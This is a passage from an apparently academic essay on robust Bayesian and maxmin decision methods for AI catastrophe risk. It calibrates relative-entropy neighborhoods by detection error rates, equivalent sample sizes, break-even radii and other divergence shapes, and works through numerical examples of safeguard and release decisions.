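Over the first five years, the two models give catastrophe probabilities of 0.70 and 1.96 percent. An analyst who uses those five years to choose between the models would therefore have an error rate of 49.4 percent, barely below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Waiting all 75 years lowers the error rate only to about 42 percent.

An error rate of 20 percent by 2100 requires a gap of 60 percentage points between the two probabilities. The ball then has a radius of about 1.03 nats and extends to a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the maxmin rule, the analyst prefers any safeguard that is certain to work and costs less than 70 percent of the loss. If the analyst requires an error rate of 20 percent after only five years, the ball includes models in which catastrophe by 2100 is practically certain. With a minimum error rate of 5 percent by 2100,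 the ball includes models in which the probability of catastrophe is 100 percent.

A calibration that works well in macroeconomics rules out almost nothing when applied to AI risk, because consumption data provide hundreds of chances to notice a small error, while the century provides only one outcome. If that outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to record it. If the analyst could instead watch sixteen independent civilizations develop AI, each with the same probability of catastrophe, her error rate in telling a 10 percent probability from a 25.7 percent one would drop to just below 20 percent.

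Smaller accidents are more frequent than catastrophes, and data on them would help to test many alternatives to the reference, but not the worst case. The worst case keeps all the outcomes without a catastrophe in their original proportions. Among futures that reach 2100 safely, every pattern of smaller accidents is therefore exactly as likely under the worst case as under the reference, so even a complete record of those accidents could not distinguish the two.

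Balter (2015) later proposed setting the radius by a hypothetical test at a future date, which makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't supply more data. The set contains every model for which the test's power, its chance of rejecting the baseline if that model is right, does not exceed a chosen level. Balter illustrates this with an investment problem. For AI, suppose a test in 2100 rejects the 10 percent reference if a catastrophe has happened. The test wrongly rejects a correct reference 10 percent of the time, and its power against any alternative equals that alternative's probability of catastrophe. Setting the level at 80 percent keeps every probability up to 80 percent in the set, which gives a radius of about 1.36 nats.

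Anderson and colleagues consider their test too simple in some ways, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad and forces a choice after a fixed time. They still find it useful for limiting how much caution is reasonable. For AI, a high error rate is at best a reason not to dismiss an alternative, and it doesn't show that the alternative deserves as much protection as any other in the neighborhood.

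### Equivalent sample size

Another approach is to ask how much evidence the reference is worth. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, and let f be the frequency with which it actually occurs. A standard result in statistics says that, when n is large, 2n × D(f||p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution is below 3.84 with a probability of 95 percent. The observed frequency is therefore within 1.92/n nats of p about 95 percent of the time. If the reference is worth n comparable cases, the matching radius is

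η ≈ 1.92/n

If a reference estimate of 10 percent carries as much evidence as 100 cases, its neighborhood has a radius of 0.019 and an upper probability of 16.4 percent. The upper probability rises to 25.3 percent with 20 cases, 43.9 percent with five, and 93.5 percent with one.

The approximation is rough for small samples and rare events. With 20 cases and a probability of 10 percent, the observed frequency falls inside the ball only 87 percent of the time, mainly because there is a 12 percent chance of seeing no events. A confidence region around an observed frequency f uses f as the first argument of the relative entropy, D(f||p), while the ball uses its center as the second argument. The two regions are nearly the same when there are many cases, but not when there are only a few.

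It is much harder to say what n means when no AI catastrophe has ever happened. Setting n to the number of experts surveyed would make it too large, because their forecasts are not independent observations. The experts read much of the same research and share many of its blind spots, so doubling the size of the panel would not double the evidence. If each of LEAP's 339 experts counted as a case, the radius would be 0.0057, and the panel's median of 5 percent for 2100 would have an upper probability of only 7.5 percent.

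Earlier dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, are separate cases, but it is unclear which resemble advanced AI closely enough to count. None has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so a reference estimate of 10 percent can't be a summary of their record.

A thought experiment can replace the count. Suppose we learned that another civilization, comparable to ours, had developed advanced AI and suffered a catastrophe. If the reference of 10 percent is worth n cases, the new estimate should be (0.1n + 1)/(n + 1). Someone who would move to 14.5 percent is treating the reference as worth 19 cases, which gives a radius of 0.10. Someone who would move to 25 percent is treating it as worth five, which gives 0.38. The question is at least about AI, but people have little practice in answering it, and moderate differences in their answers change the radius almost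 fourfold. Nobody has been able to check the reference estimate against outcomes, so a single-digit n, which gives a radius above 0.2, seems easier to defend than one in the hundreds.

### Borrowing a radius from other choices

A person's choices in a simpler problem might also indicate how much caution to use. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* (Kasa, 2012) mentions Strzalecki's comparison of urn bets as a way to calibrate robustness, and the same method can set the radius of a relative-entropy neighborhood. Suppose someone cares only about the expected amount of money and would pay at most $39 for a $100 bet on drawing red from an urn with unknown proportions. Under the maxmin rule, the lowest probability of red in the neighborhood is then 39 percent. If the reference probability is 50 percent, the radius is 0.024 nats. The same radius around a 10 percent estimate of AI catastrophe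 gives an upper probability of 17.2 percent.

There is no good reason to expect the radius for AI risk to equal the radius for the urn. The person knows that the only thing unknown about the urn is the number of red balls and that nothing outside the urn matters, but knows neither of these things about AI. Similarly, Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, find that although economists commonly take a measure of risk aversion from one setting and use it in another, doing the same mechanically is unappealing for some forms of aversion to ambiguity and misspecification.

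### Inspecting the worst case

An analyst can also set the radius with the statistician I. J. Good's test of whether a sensible person could hold the worst-case distribution. The analyst computes the worst case at increasing radii and stops while it is still credible. Hansen and Sargent recommend a version of this "in the spirit of Good (1952)". They vary the strength of the concern about ambiguity and about misspecification separately and look at how the worst case responds to each. The decision maker can then see which kind of doubt deserves the most attention.

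Inspection is most informative when the reference has some structure. In the three-step pathway discussed earlier, each step has a probability of 50 percent and the steps are independent. As the radius grows, the worst case changes as follows:

| Radius | Catastrophe | Each step by itself | Third step, once two have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 24.1% | 57% | 69% |
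| 0.247 | 40.5% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 54.3% | 74% | 89% |

Someone who can't judge a radius of 0.247 may still have an opinion about the third row, and may find it credible because AI developers compete with one another. The last row requires a stronger common cause, and a skeptic could reasonably ask what that cause is.

With a single yes/no event, the worst case is just a higher probability, so there is much less to inspect. Anyone who can say that 25 percent is credible and 40 percent is not could name the highest credible probability at the start and calculate the radius from it. This is still a sensible way to choose the radius, and more honest than presenting it as a technical result. The calculated radius becomes useful if the decision maker applies it to a more detailed distribution, where naming a limit for every outcome would be impractical. A decision maker could also make the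 radius large enough to cover the experts' estimates, but the most extreme estimates would then determine it, just as they determine the hull.

Watson and Holmes suggest some rules of thumb for references that consist of many simulated outcomes. The analyst can plot the worst-case weights on the simulations and check whether a few simulations carry nearly all the weight. As an upper limit, they propose the radius at which 1 percent of the simulations carry 99 percent of the probability, which is about 4.5 nats. This limit has no effect in the AI example, because a ball of radius 2.303 nats around 10 percent already contains every probability.

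An analyst can also describe a radius by how much probability the worst case moves. In a study of when to begin breast cancer screening and how often to repeat it, radii of roughly 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 correspond to moving 2, 5 and 10 percent of the probability. These numbers don't carry over to other problems. With a reference estimate of 10 percent, moving 2, 5 or 10 percentage points from safety to catastrophe takes a radius of only 0.002, 0.012 or 0.044 nats. The analyst therefore has to redo the calculation for each reference.

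### Precedents in climate economics

Climate policy is probably the large application of these methods closest to AI risk, because planners there also face possible severe losses, disagree about the models and cannot repeat the experiment. *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2019) uses tools from decision theory and asset pricing to combine uncertainty about how emissions affect the climate with uncertainty about how climate change affects the economy.

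In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2021), the same economists consider risk, ambiguity and misspecification together. Their method reduces many sources of uncertainty to a description with only a few dimensions, which depends on how averse an imagined social planner is to uncertainty. Changing the planner's aversion parameters shows how policy responds to greater caution. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Hansen (2025) asks how much weight policy should give to best guesses and how much to potentially bad outcomes, and whether to act now or wait to learn more.

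*How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024) studies the transition to a carbon-neutral economy in a stylized model and finds that uncertainty about technological innovation matters most. In the model, a prudent planner cuts emissions immediately and invests substantially in research and development. This is a reason not to model AI policy as a single choice between a precaution and nothing, since caution may favor a combination of acts.

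Anderson and Brock, who also study climate policy, stay closer to the statistical approach. Their calibration is similar in spirit to detection error probabilities but needs much less computation. They find that robust decision makers who deny that climate change affects the economy behave very much like people who believe that it does. The denier's reference model leaves out the damage, but the surrounding set of models includes some of it.

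A skeptic about AI could end up in the same position, depending on the radius. Suppose that a catastrophe would bring a loss of 100 and that a precaution costing 15 would rule it out. Under the maxmin rule, a skeptic whose reference is 0.1 percent takes the precaution only if the radius is above 0.61 nats. At 0.1 nats, someone with a reference of 10 percent takes the precaution but the skeptic doesn't, and at 0.7 they both take it. The climate studies offer a model for reporting how policy changes with caution, but they don't provide a radius for AI, because the data, the losses and the available acts differ.

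### The break-even radius

The most useful approach is to reverse the usual order, as the previous calculation did. The decision maker calculates the break-even radius, which is the smallest radius at which the recommended act changes, rather than choosing a radius first and then asking what to do. Debate can then focus on whether the reference might be wrong by that much.

With a loss of 100 and a precaution costing 15, the maxmin rule changes its recommendation when the upper probability reaches 15 percent. The break-even radius is therefore D(0.15||p). From a reference of 10 percent it is the 0.012 nats calculated earlier, and from a reference of 2 percent it is 0.181, about fifteen times as large. The table translates the break-even radius for four references into the terms of the earlier methods:

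| Reference | Break-even radius | Forecast for a fair coin | Equivalent cases | Detection error rate by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 | 58% | 157 | 47.5% |
| 5% | 0.070 | 68% | 27 | 45.0% |
| 2% | 0.181 | 78% | 11 | 43.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.614 | 92% | 3 | 42.6% |

If the reference estimate is 10 percent, someone who opposes the precaution must hold that the estimate is at least as reliable as a frequency from 157 comparable cases. That is very hard to believe about AI. People who prefer radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 can all support the precaution without agreeing on a radius.

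With a reference estimate of 2 percent, the precaution is rejected at a radius of 0.1 and accepted at a radius of 0.5. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the probability could be as high as 15 percent. A supporter of the precaution can point to a route to catastrophe that the estimate leaves out, or to experts whose earlier forecasts of AI progress were too low. An opponent can reply that the estimate already allows for such errors, or that several independent lines of reasoning lead to it. If the 2 percent were a frequency from 50 or more cases, the radius would be at most about 0.04, and the precaution would be rejected. Nobody has such a record, so the opponent needs some other reason to trust the estimate that much.

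It is hard to debate how large η should be because the number has no obvious meaning. The break-even radius replaces that question with a claim about a particular probability, which evidence and argument can support or undermine. It also lets readers with different levels of caution use the same analysis. The calculation can't settle how much error in the reference estimate a responsible decision maker should guard against.

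The result is only as reliable as the assumed payoffs. If the precaution costs 30 instead of 15, the break-even radius from a reference of 10 percent rises from 0.012 to 0.154. If the precaution costs 15 but can fail, leaving a 0.5 percent probability of catastrophe, it becomes the better act at a radius of about 0.030. It stops being the better act at about 4.1 nats, because catastrophe is then so likely in the worst case, even with the precaution, that the protection is no longer worth its cost. An analyst should therefore plot the worst-case losses over the whole range of radii before reporting a single break-even value.

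Watson and Holmes anticipated much of this. They recommend plotting the range of expected losses for each act against the radius and looking for where the curves cross. They define an act as dominated up to some radius if it is not the best choice under any distribution within that radius. In the example with a perfect precaution and a reference of 10 percent, the precaution is dominated up to the break-even radius of 0.0122 nats.

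Acting as soon as the radius passes break-even has a weakness. Just beyond that radius, the maxmin rule recommends the precaution even though it is the worse act under almost every distribution in the ball. Watson and Holmes report a similar conflict in a synthetic example about vaccination. Leaving policy unchanged has the lower expected loss, but vaccination is better in the worst case once the radius reaches a very small value. Yet when they vary the model at random around the reference, leaving policy unchanged is still more likely to be the best choice.

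A small break-even radius therefore shows that a slight pessimistic error would reverse the recommendation, but not that a reversal is likely. One check is to compare each act's regret, the amount by which it could turn out worse than the alternative. With a reference of 10 percent, the largest regret is 15 units for both acts at a radius of 0.154, where the ball runs from zero to 30 percent. Someone who wants to minimize the largest regret would take the precaution only if the radius were at least that large, which is more than twelve times the break-even value.

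## Gamma-minimax analysis and other neighborhood shapes

Relative entropy is one of several ways to measure how far an alternative departs from a reference estimate. Robust Bayesian statisticians have worked with many such measures. Two decision makers who measure departures differently can agree that a reference of 10 percent might really be 25.7 percent and still give very different upper probabilities for a catastrophe that they both put at 0.1 percent.

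### Classes of priors

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Statisticians write Γ for the set of priors that fit what they know. Watson and Holmes think the difficulty is choosing a Γ that captures plausible doubt about the starting model but is still easy to specify and compute with.

A Gamma-minimax rule is a plan that assigns an act to every possible result of an experiment. For each prior in the set Γ, the statistician averages each plan's loss over the unknown state of the world and the possible data, then picks the plan whose highest average is lowest. As Vidakovic (2000) explains in *Γ-Minimax*, this is the ordinary Bayesian plan when Γ contains a single prior and the minimax plan when Γ contains every prior. In the conditional version, the statistician waits for the data, updates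 every prior in Γ, and picks the act whose highest expected loss is lowest.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a developer must release or withhold an AI system. Releasing a dangerous system brings a loss of 100, and withholding a safe one brings a loss of 50 in forgone benefits. The other two outcomes bring no loss. The reference probability of danger is 10 percent and the radius is 0.1 nats, so Γ contains probabilities of danger from 0.09 to 25.7 percent. A test raises an alarm for 60 percent of dangerous systems and 30 percent of safe ones.

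Before the test, the best plan is to withhold the system if the alarm sounds and release it otherwise. Its highest expected loss is 21.4, compared with 25.7 for releasing the system whatever the test shows. An alarm doubles the odds of danger, so the updated probability of danger ranges from 0.18 to 40.9 percent. The highest expected loss is then 40.9 for releasing the system and 49.9 for withholding it. A developer who applies the conditional rule therefore releases the system after an alarm, contrary to the plan.

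The two versions disagree because, before the alarm, the developer evaluates the whole plan against one distribution at a time. The worst case is a 25.7 percent probability of danger, which makes withholding the better response to an alarm. After the alarm, the developer compares releasing at the highest probability of danger in the range with withholding at the lowest. If no data are expected before the decision, both versions reduce to the maxmin rule.

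A relative-entropy ball is one possible Γ. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) uses it for parameters that no amount of data can pin down. One example is how strongly labor supply responds to wages, which data on wages and employment cannot fully separate from the response of demand. Other economists had used earlier studies to propose a prior for this elasticity that puts 90 percent of the probability between 0.1 and 2.2. A researcher may trust those studies but not the exact shape of the prior, so the paper surrounds such a prior with a ball and applies the conditional rule. It sets the radius from the range of averages that the researcher finds reasonable for some familiar parameter. Similarly, there are hardly any data to correct an estimate of AI catastrophe.

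Watson and Holmes center the ball on the updated distribution instead of the prior. They point out that the worst-case distribution in this ball is also what an ordinary Bayesian update would produce from a different prior, the original one multiplied by exp(λ × loss). Because the loss depends on the act, each act has its own implied prior.

### Five shapes for a yes/no event

In a contamination neighborhood, the reference distribution applies with probability 1 − ε and some other distribution applies with probability ε. If the other distribution can be anything, catastrophe is certain under the worst one, so the upper probability of catastrophe is (1 − ε)p + ε, where p is the reference probability. In a total-variation neighborhood, the probability of any event can differ from its reference value by at most δ, so the upper probability is p + δ.

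Chi-square divergence adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the reference probability. For a yes/no event it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so limiting it to c gives an upper probability of p + √(cp(1 − p)). One can also cap the odds of catastrophe at k times the reference odds. With many outcomes, a similar limit on the ratio between any two probabilities gives a density-ratio-bounded class, which Bose discusses in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*.

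To compare the shapes fairly, we can set each one so that a reference of 10 percent has the upper probability of 25.7 percent that a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.1 gives. That requires an ε of 0.174, a δ of 0.157, a c of 0.273 and a k of 3.11. Applying the same settings to other references gives these upper probabilities:

| Shape | Reference 50% | 10% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
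| Contamination | 58.7% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| Total variation | 65.7% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Relative entropy | 72.0% | 25.7% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Chi-square | 76.1% | 25.7% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Odds-ratio cap | 75.7% | 25.7% | 0.31% | 0.0003% |

At a reference estimate of 0.1 percent, the highest upper probability is more than fifty times the lowest. Suppose the catastrophe has a loss of 100 and a precaution would rule it out. If the precaution itself has a loss of 1, taking it is the maxmin choice under every shape except the odds-ratio cap. If its loss is 3, chi-square is also an exception, and if its loss is 10, taking it is the maxmin choice only under contamination and total variation. For unlikely catastrophes, the choice of shape can matter more than moderate changes in the radius. Raising the radius of the relative-entropy ball from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its upper probability from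 3.7 to 12.7 percent, which is still below the upper probability for contamination at its original setting.

The shapes also differ in how much a better argument for safety lowers the upper probability. Suppose research lowers the reference from 0.1 percent to one in a million. With an odds-ratio cap, the upper probability falls a thousandfold, in proportion to the reference. With chi-square, it falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the reference. With relative entropy, it falls only by a factor of three, because of the logarithm discussed earlier. With contamination, it hardly falls, because it is at least ε whatever the reference is.

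The choice of neighborhood should depend on which kind of mistake the decision maker fears. An odds-ratio cap suits someone who trusts the general approach but thinks experts may have misjudged the strength of the evidence by a factor of about three. Contamination suits someone who fears that the whole argument behind the estimate is wrong, which was the worry raised earlier about very low estimates. But the argument could fail without catastrophe being certain. Statisticians usually restrict the contaminating distributions for this reason, for instance to those with a single peak. That restriction means little for a yes/no event, but a ceiling on the probability serves the same purpose. If the probability of catastrophe is at most 10 percent when the argument fails, an ε of 0.174 gives an upper probability of 1.8 percent, compared with 17.5 percent without the ceiling.

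This restricted form of contamination seems easiest to debate because people can argue about both of its numbers directly. Relative entropy gives a similar degree of caution at a reference estimate of 0.1 percent, but nobody chose that degree by thinking about how the estimate might fail.

### Which catastrophe the worst case favors

When catastrophes differ in severity, the shape also affects which of them the worst case makes more likely. The earlier example had an 8 percent chance of a recoverable catastrophe with a loss of 40 and a 2 percent chance of a permanent one with a loss of 100. At the settings above, the worst cases are:

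| Shape | Recoverable | Permanent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8.0% | 2.0% | 5.2 |
| Contamination | 6.6% | 19.1% | 21.7 |
| Total variation | 8.0% | 17.7% | 20.9 |
| Relative entropy | 13.6% | 9.5% | 15.0 |
| Chi-square | 16.4% | 7.7% | 14.3 |
| Ratio cap | 20.5% | 5.1% | 13.4 |

The total probability of catastrophe is between 23 and 26 percent in every worst case, but the split between recoverable and permanent catastrophe differs greatly. Under contamination, all the added probability goes to the permanent kind, because contamination doesn't restrict where it can go. Under the ratio cap, both kinds become more likely by the same factor, so the recoverable kind remains four times as likely as the permanent one. Relative entropy gives a split between these two.

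The choice between a safeguard against permanent loss of control and one against recoverable accidents may therefore depend on the neighborhood's shape. Suppose the safeguards cost the same, and each completely prevents one kind of catastrophe without changing the probability of the other. With a contamination neighborhood, the worst-case expected loss is 0.826 × 3.2 + 0.174 × 40, or 9.6, if the permanent kind is prevented, and 19.1 if the recoverable kind is prevented. With a ratio cap, the corresponding figures are 8.5 and 6.0, so the safeguard against recoverable accidents becomes the better choice.

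### The case for relative entropy

For a single decision, convenience is a weak reason to prefer relative entropy, though it is the most common argument for it. Tilting makes the worst case easy to compute, but the other worst cases in the table also take only a few lines of arithmetic. With chi-square, for example, the worst expected loss is the reference mean plus √c standard deviations, provided that no probability becomes negative.

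The chain rule is a better reason. For a process with two stages, the total relative entropy is the relative entropy of the first stage plus the average relative entropy of the second, where the alternative distribution supplies the weights. This explains the earlier total for the three-step pathway that stops at the first failure. Each changed step takes 0.0823 nats, and the alternative reaches the second step 70 percent of the time and the third step 49 percent of the time:

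0.0823 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 0.180 nats

An analyst can therefore divide a radius among the steps of a process and see how much error the calculation allows at each one. The other measures do not add across steps. If three steps are independent and always observed, changing all three instead of one triples relative entropy, from 0.082 to 0.247, while total variation rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and chi-square from 0.16 to 0.56.

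Relative entropy also limits total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than √(η/2), which is 22.4 percentage points at a radius of 0.1. Watson and Holmes misstate this link as a claim that relative entropy never exceeds the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. Raising a probability from 10 percent to certainty is a counterexample, with a relative entropy of 2.303 and an L1 distance of 1.8.

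Watson and Holmes also consider a decision maker who penalizes departures from the reference and whose loss is a sum over batches of data. She can find the worst-case distribution for all the data at once, or for one batch at a time, using each result as the reference for the next batch. Watson and Holmes prove (Theorem 4.2) that, among a broad family of divergences, only relative entropy guarantees that both methods give the same distribution however she divides the data.

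An advantage of relative entropy is that tilting gives the same probability whether the decision maker considers a loss all at once or in parts. Suppose the loss of 100 from a catastrophe comes in two parts of 50, the reference is 10 percent, and θ is 114. Each part multiplies the odds by exp(50/114), or 1.55, so the probability rises to 14.7 percent and then to 21.1 percent, the same as for the whole loss at once. With chi-square and a penalty of 40 per unit, the results differ. The whole loss at once gives 21.3 percent, but the two parts give 15.6 percent and then 23.9 percent.

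The proof that nothing else works needs only two outcomes. If g is the function that defines the divergence, the coherence requirement implies that its derivative satisfies

g′(xy) = g′(x) + g′(y) − g′(1)

Apart from an added constant, g′ therefore turns multiplication into addition. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, and integrating the logarithm recovers relative entropy.

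Theorem 4.2 applies to the penalty form but not to a ball of fixed radius. A ball of radius 0.1 raises a reference of 10 percent to 25.7 percent, whatever the size of the loss. If the decision maker then takes 25.7 percent as the new reference and considers the second part of the loss with the same radius, she arrives at 46.5 percent. The theorem therefore cannot justify measuring a fixed radius in relative entropy.

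### Objections from other statisticians

Several statisticians and economists published comments on Watson and Holmes's paper. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, question whether the coherence requirement is relevant. They think the worst case makes sense only after all the data have arrived, so they see no reason to compute one partway through and use it as a prior for the remaining data. They are also puzzled that each act has its own distribution. This seems reasonable to them for evaluating a given act but hard to interpret when the aim is to find a new act.

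Their most serious objection is that a ball of fixed radius can give a "fake impression of robustness". A large data set usually concentrates the updated distribution in a narrow range, even if the model is wrong, and a ball around that distribution is then narrow too. In their example, which uses squared error, the range of expected losses shrinks as the data accumulate, so the estimate looks robust although the model may be badly misspecified.

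The same can happen with an estimate of AI risk. Suppose analysts fit a model to a large record of minor accidents and estimate the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and a roughly normal distribution. A ball of radius 0.1 around that distribution can raise the average by only 0.45 standard errors, to 10.04 percent. If catastrophes do not follow the pattern of minor accidents, the true probability could be far higher or lower. A ball of the same radius around the event itself reaches 25.7 percent, because whether the catastrophe happens is uncertain even if analysts are sure of its probability. The objection strengthens the earlier case for drawing the ball around the event itself.

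Robert and Rousseau suggest that L1 neighborhoods might behave differently but consider this "far from certain". L1 neighborhoods do behave differently in the accident example. With a δ of 0.157, the worst case moves 15.7 percent of the weight from values near 10 percent to a probability of one, which raises the average to 24.1 percent.

Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, accepts relative-entropy balls when the loss does not involve data that the decision maker has already seen. When it does, he finds it unnatural to assume a worst case, since there is no uncertainty about those data. His objection does not apply to the loss from a future AI catastrophe, which does not involve data already seen. But Theorem 4.2 concerns a loss that is a sum over observed data, so his objection makes the theorem less persuasive even for someone who, like him,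 accepts the ball for other losses.

Grünwald also stresses that a model can be adequate for one purpose and poor for another. When errors are not normally distributed, a standard regression that assumes they are can still give the best available predictions of an average but predict the median badly. Similarly, an AI risk model that forecasts the number of ordinary incidents well may give little information about the chance of the largest ones, and using a single radius for both purposes would not account for this difference.

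Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, think that drawing a neighborhood around a finished analysis may be ad hoc. They would build the extra uncertainty into the model from the start and let the data determine the neighborhood's size. This is attractive where data are plentiful, but for AI catastrophe the data would have little influence on the size. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, describe a more general dilemma. Someone who knew exactly how a model was wrong would fix it, but allowing for too many kinds of error may leave little of value to say about the decision.

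Watson and Holmes offer an alternative without a hard boundary, which Robert and Rousseau prefer. The method draws random distributions around the reference from a Dirichlet process, with a larger concentration α expressing more trust in the reference. For a yes/no event with a reference of 10 percent and an α of 10, the random probability follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. It exceeds 15 percent in 23 percent of draws (0.85⁹), and in those draws it is better to take a precaution that costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100. The draws still average 10 percent, so a decision maker who minimizes expected loss declines the precaution, and the method measures how fragile that choice is without recommending extra caution.

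### Outcomes that the reference excludes

Relative entropy, chi-square and the ratio cap all keep an outcome at zero probability if the reference gives it zero. But with the settings above, such an outcome can have a probability of 17.4 percent under contamination and 15.7 percent under total variation.

A contamination neighborhood can cover outcomes that the reference estimate left out, but only if the analyst lists them and assigns each a loss. If one listed outcome is worse than all the others, the worst case puts all the contaminating probability on it. With a contamination of 0.174, adding an outcome with a loss of 10,000 raises the worst expected loss by more than 1,700, however implausible the outcome is. To prevent this, the analyst has to restrict the contaminating distributions or cap the loss.

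Wasserstein distance offers more control because the analyst chooses the distances between outcomes. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the reference gives a quiet period 90 percent, a serious accident 10 percent and a catastrophe zero, and that the catastrophe is at distance 10 from a quiet period and 2 from an accident. With a radius of 0.1, up to 5 percentage points can move from accident to catastrophe, since 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the reference gave accidents zero probability too, only 1 point could move to catastrophe, since 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The upper probability of an unprecedented catastrophe therefore depends on how much probability the reference gives to events that resemble it.

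This dependence is appealing because people often think of a large AI catastrophe as an accident that gets out of control. But nobody can measure whether catastrophe is five times closer to an accident than to a quiet period. If the distance from accident to catastrophe were 4 instead of 2, the upper probability would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. An analyst who distinguishes only catastrophe from no catastrophe has one distance to choose, and the upper probability is p plus the ratio of the radius to that distance. Wasserstein distance is then total variation in different units.

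Wasserstein distance also avoids an oddity of relative entropy. Watson and Holmes note that two distributions can be infinitely far apart in relative entropy even when their expected losses are practically the same. For example, suppose one distribution puts all its probability on a loss of 10 and another puts all of it on a loss of 10.001. Their relative entropy is infinite, but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 if distance is the difference in loss.

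For AI catastrophe, adding a residual category to the reference is usually simpler than switching to one of these shapes. The analyst has to choose only one small probability, whereas Wasserstein distance requires specifying distances between outcomes. Specifying them is worth the effort mainly when there are many outcomes and the analyst has some basis for judging which are similar.

### When the worst case is a belief one could hold

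*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives conditions under which a person who held the worst-case distribution would choose the act that the robust rule recommends. Whether they would do so is a question related to Good's test.

They treat the decision as a game in which the decision maker chooses an act and Nature chooses a distribution from Γ. They define a distribution's entropy as the lowest expected loss that a decision maker who knows the distribution can achieve, so high entropy means that even the best act does badly. If the loss is a logarithmic forecasting score, this is ordinary Shannon entropy, which for a yes/no event is highest when both answers are equally likely.

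Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and acts, the losses are bounded, and Γ is closed and convex. Grünwald and Dawid prove that Γ then contains a distribution P* with the highest entropy, and that some robust act is optimal for a person who believes P*. No other distribution in Γ gives that act a higher expected loss. The act may have to be randomized. All the neighborhoods considered here are convex, so the result applies to each of them.

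The release decision shows why. After the alarm, the probability of danger, q, is between 0.18 and 40.9 percent. The expected loss is 100q if the system is released and 50(1 − q) if it is withheld. Someone who knew q would choose the act with the smaller expected loss, and that smaller loss is highest when q is one third. P* therefore assigns danger a probability of one third, where both acts have an expected loss of 33.3. The robust act is to randomize, releasing the system with a probability of one third. Its expected loss is 33.3 for every value of q, compared with a worst case of 40.9 for releasing the system with certainty.

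If the developer cannot randomize, the maxmin rule recommends release, whose worst case is a 40.9 percent probability of danger. But that probability would not justify release, because withholding the system would then have an expected loss of 29.6, compared with 40.9 for releasing it. A limited release could replace the random choice if its risks and benefits were both proportional to its scale.

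Even with randomization, finding P* does not always identify the robust act. At a one-third probability of danger, releasing, withholding and every random mixture of the two have the same expected loss, but only one mixture is robust. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example in which every act is optimal against P*.

The result makes a robust choice easier to explain, because someone can defend it as the choice of an ordinary Bayesian with a particular prior, but it doesn't show that the prior describes the world well. P* also depends on the losses. If withholding a safe system had a loss of 25 instead of 50, the probability of danger under P* after the alarm would be 20 percent instead of one third, even though the system and the evidence were the same. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy or robust Bayesian rules.

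## How the verdicts differ from those of expert hulls

On a single yes/no question, an expert hull and a relative-entropy ball can be the same set of probabilities, because the hull is an interval and every interval with ends strictly between 0 and 1 is a relative-entropy ball around some center.

To find the center r of the interval from a to b, look for the probability from which both ends have the same relative entropy. Write H(x) for the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability x, which is −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Then

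D(x||r) = −H(x) − x ln r − (1 − x) ln(1 − r)

Setting D(a||r) equal to D(b||r) and solving for r gives

ln((1 − r)/r) = (H(b) − H(a))/(b − a)

The radius is the relative entropy of either endpoint from r. The table shows the formula applied to the summit survey and to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

| Interval | Center | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 14–50% (middle half of summit answers) | 31.0% | 0.078 |
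| 5–95% (all summit answers) | 50% | 0.495 |
| 0.12–20% (skeptical and concerned groups) | 7.8% | 0.075 |

*Efficient accessible bounds to the classical capacity of quantum channels* (2019) uses the same difference of entropies to find the capacity of a noisy channel that transmits zeros and ones. Capacity is the most that can be learned about the message from the signal, on average. Here the message is which end of the interval is right, the signal is whether the catastrophe happens, and the capacity equals the radius. Deciding between two equally likely answers takes 0.693 nats, so seeing whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 would provide at most about a ninth of the information needed to decide between 14 and 50 percent.

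The maxmin rule uses only the worst case in the set, so on a yes/no question it makes no difference whether the decision maker calls the interval a hull or a ball. What matters is how high the interval goes. Suppose a precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe in the summit survey. The most that a decision maker would pay for it, as a share of the loss, is:

| Set of probabilities | Highest acceptable cost |
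|---|---|
| Survey median alone | 25% |
| Ball of radius 0.01 around the median | 31.3% |
| Ball of radius 0.1 around the median | 45.7% |
| Hull of the middle half | 50% |
| Hull of all answers | 95% |

A ball around the median would need a radius of 0.144 to reach 50 percent and 1.13 to reach 95 percent. The hull has no radius to choose, but a decision maker who finds 95 percent excessive has to decide how many answers to cut off, which has the same effect. Keeping only the middle half of the answers nearly halves the acceptable cost.

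### Three outcomes

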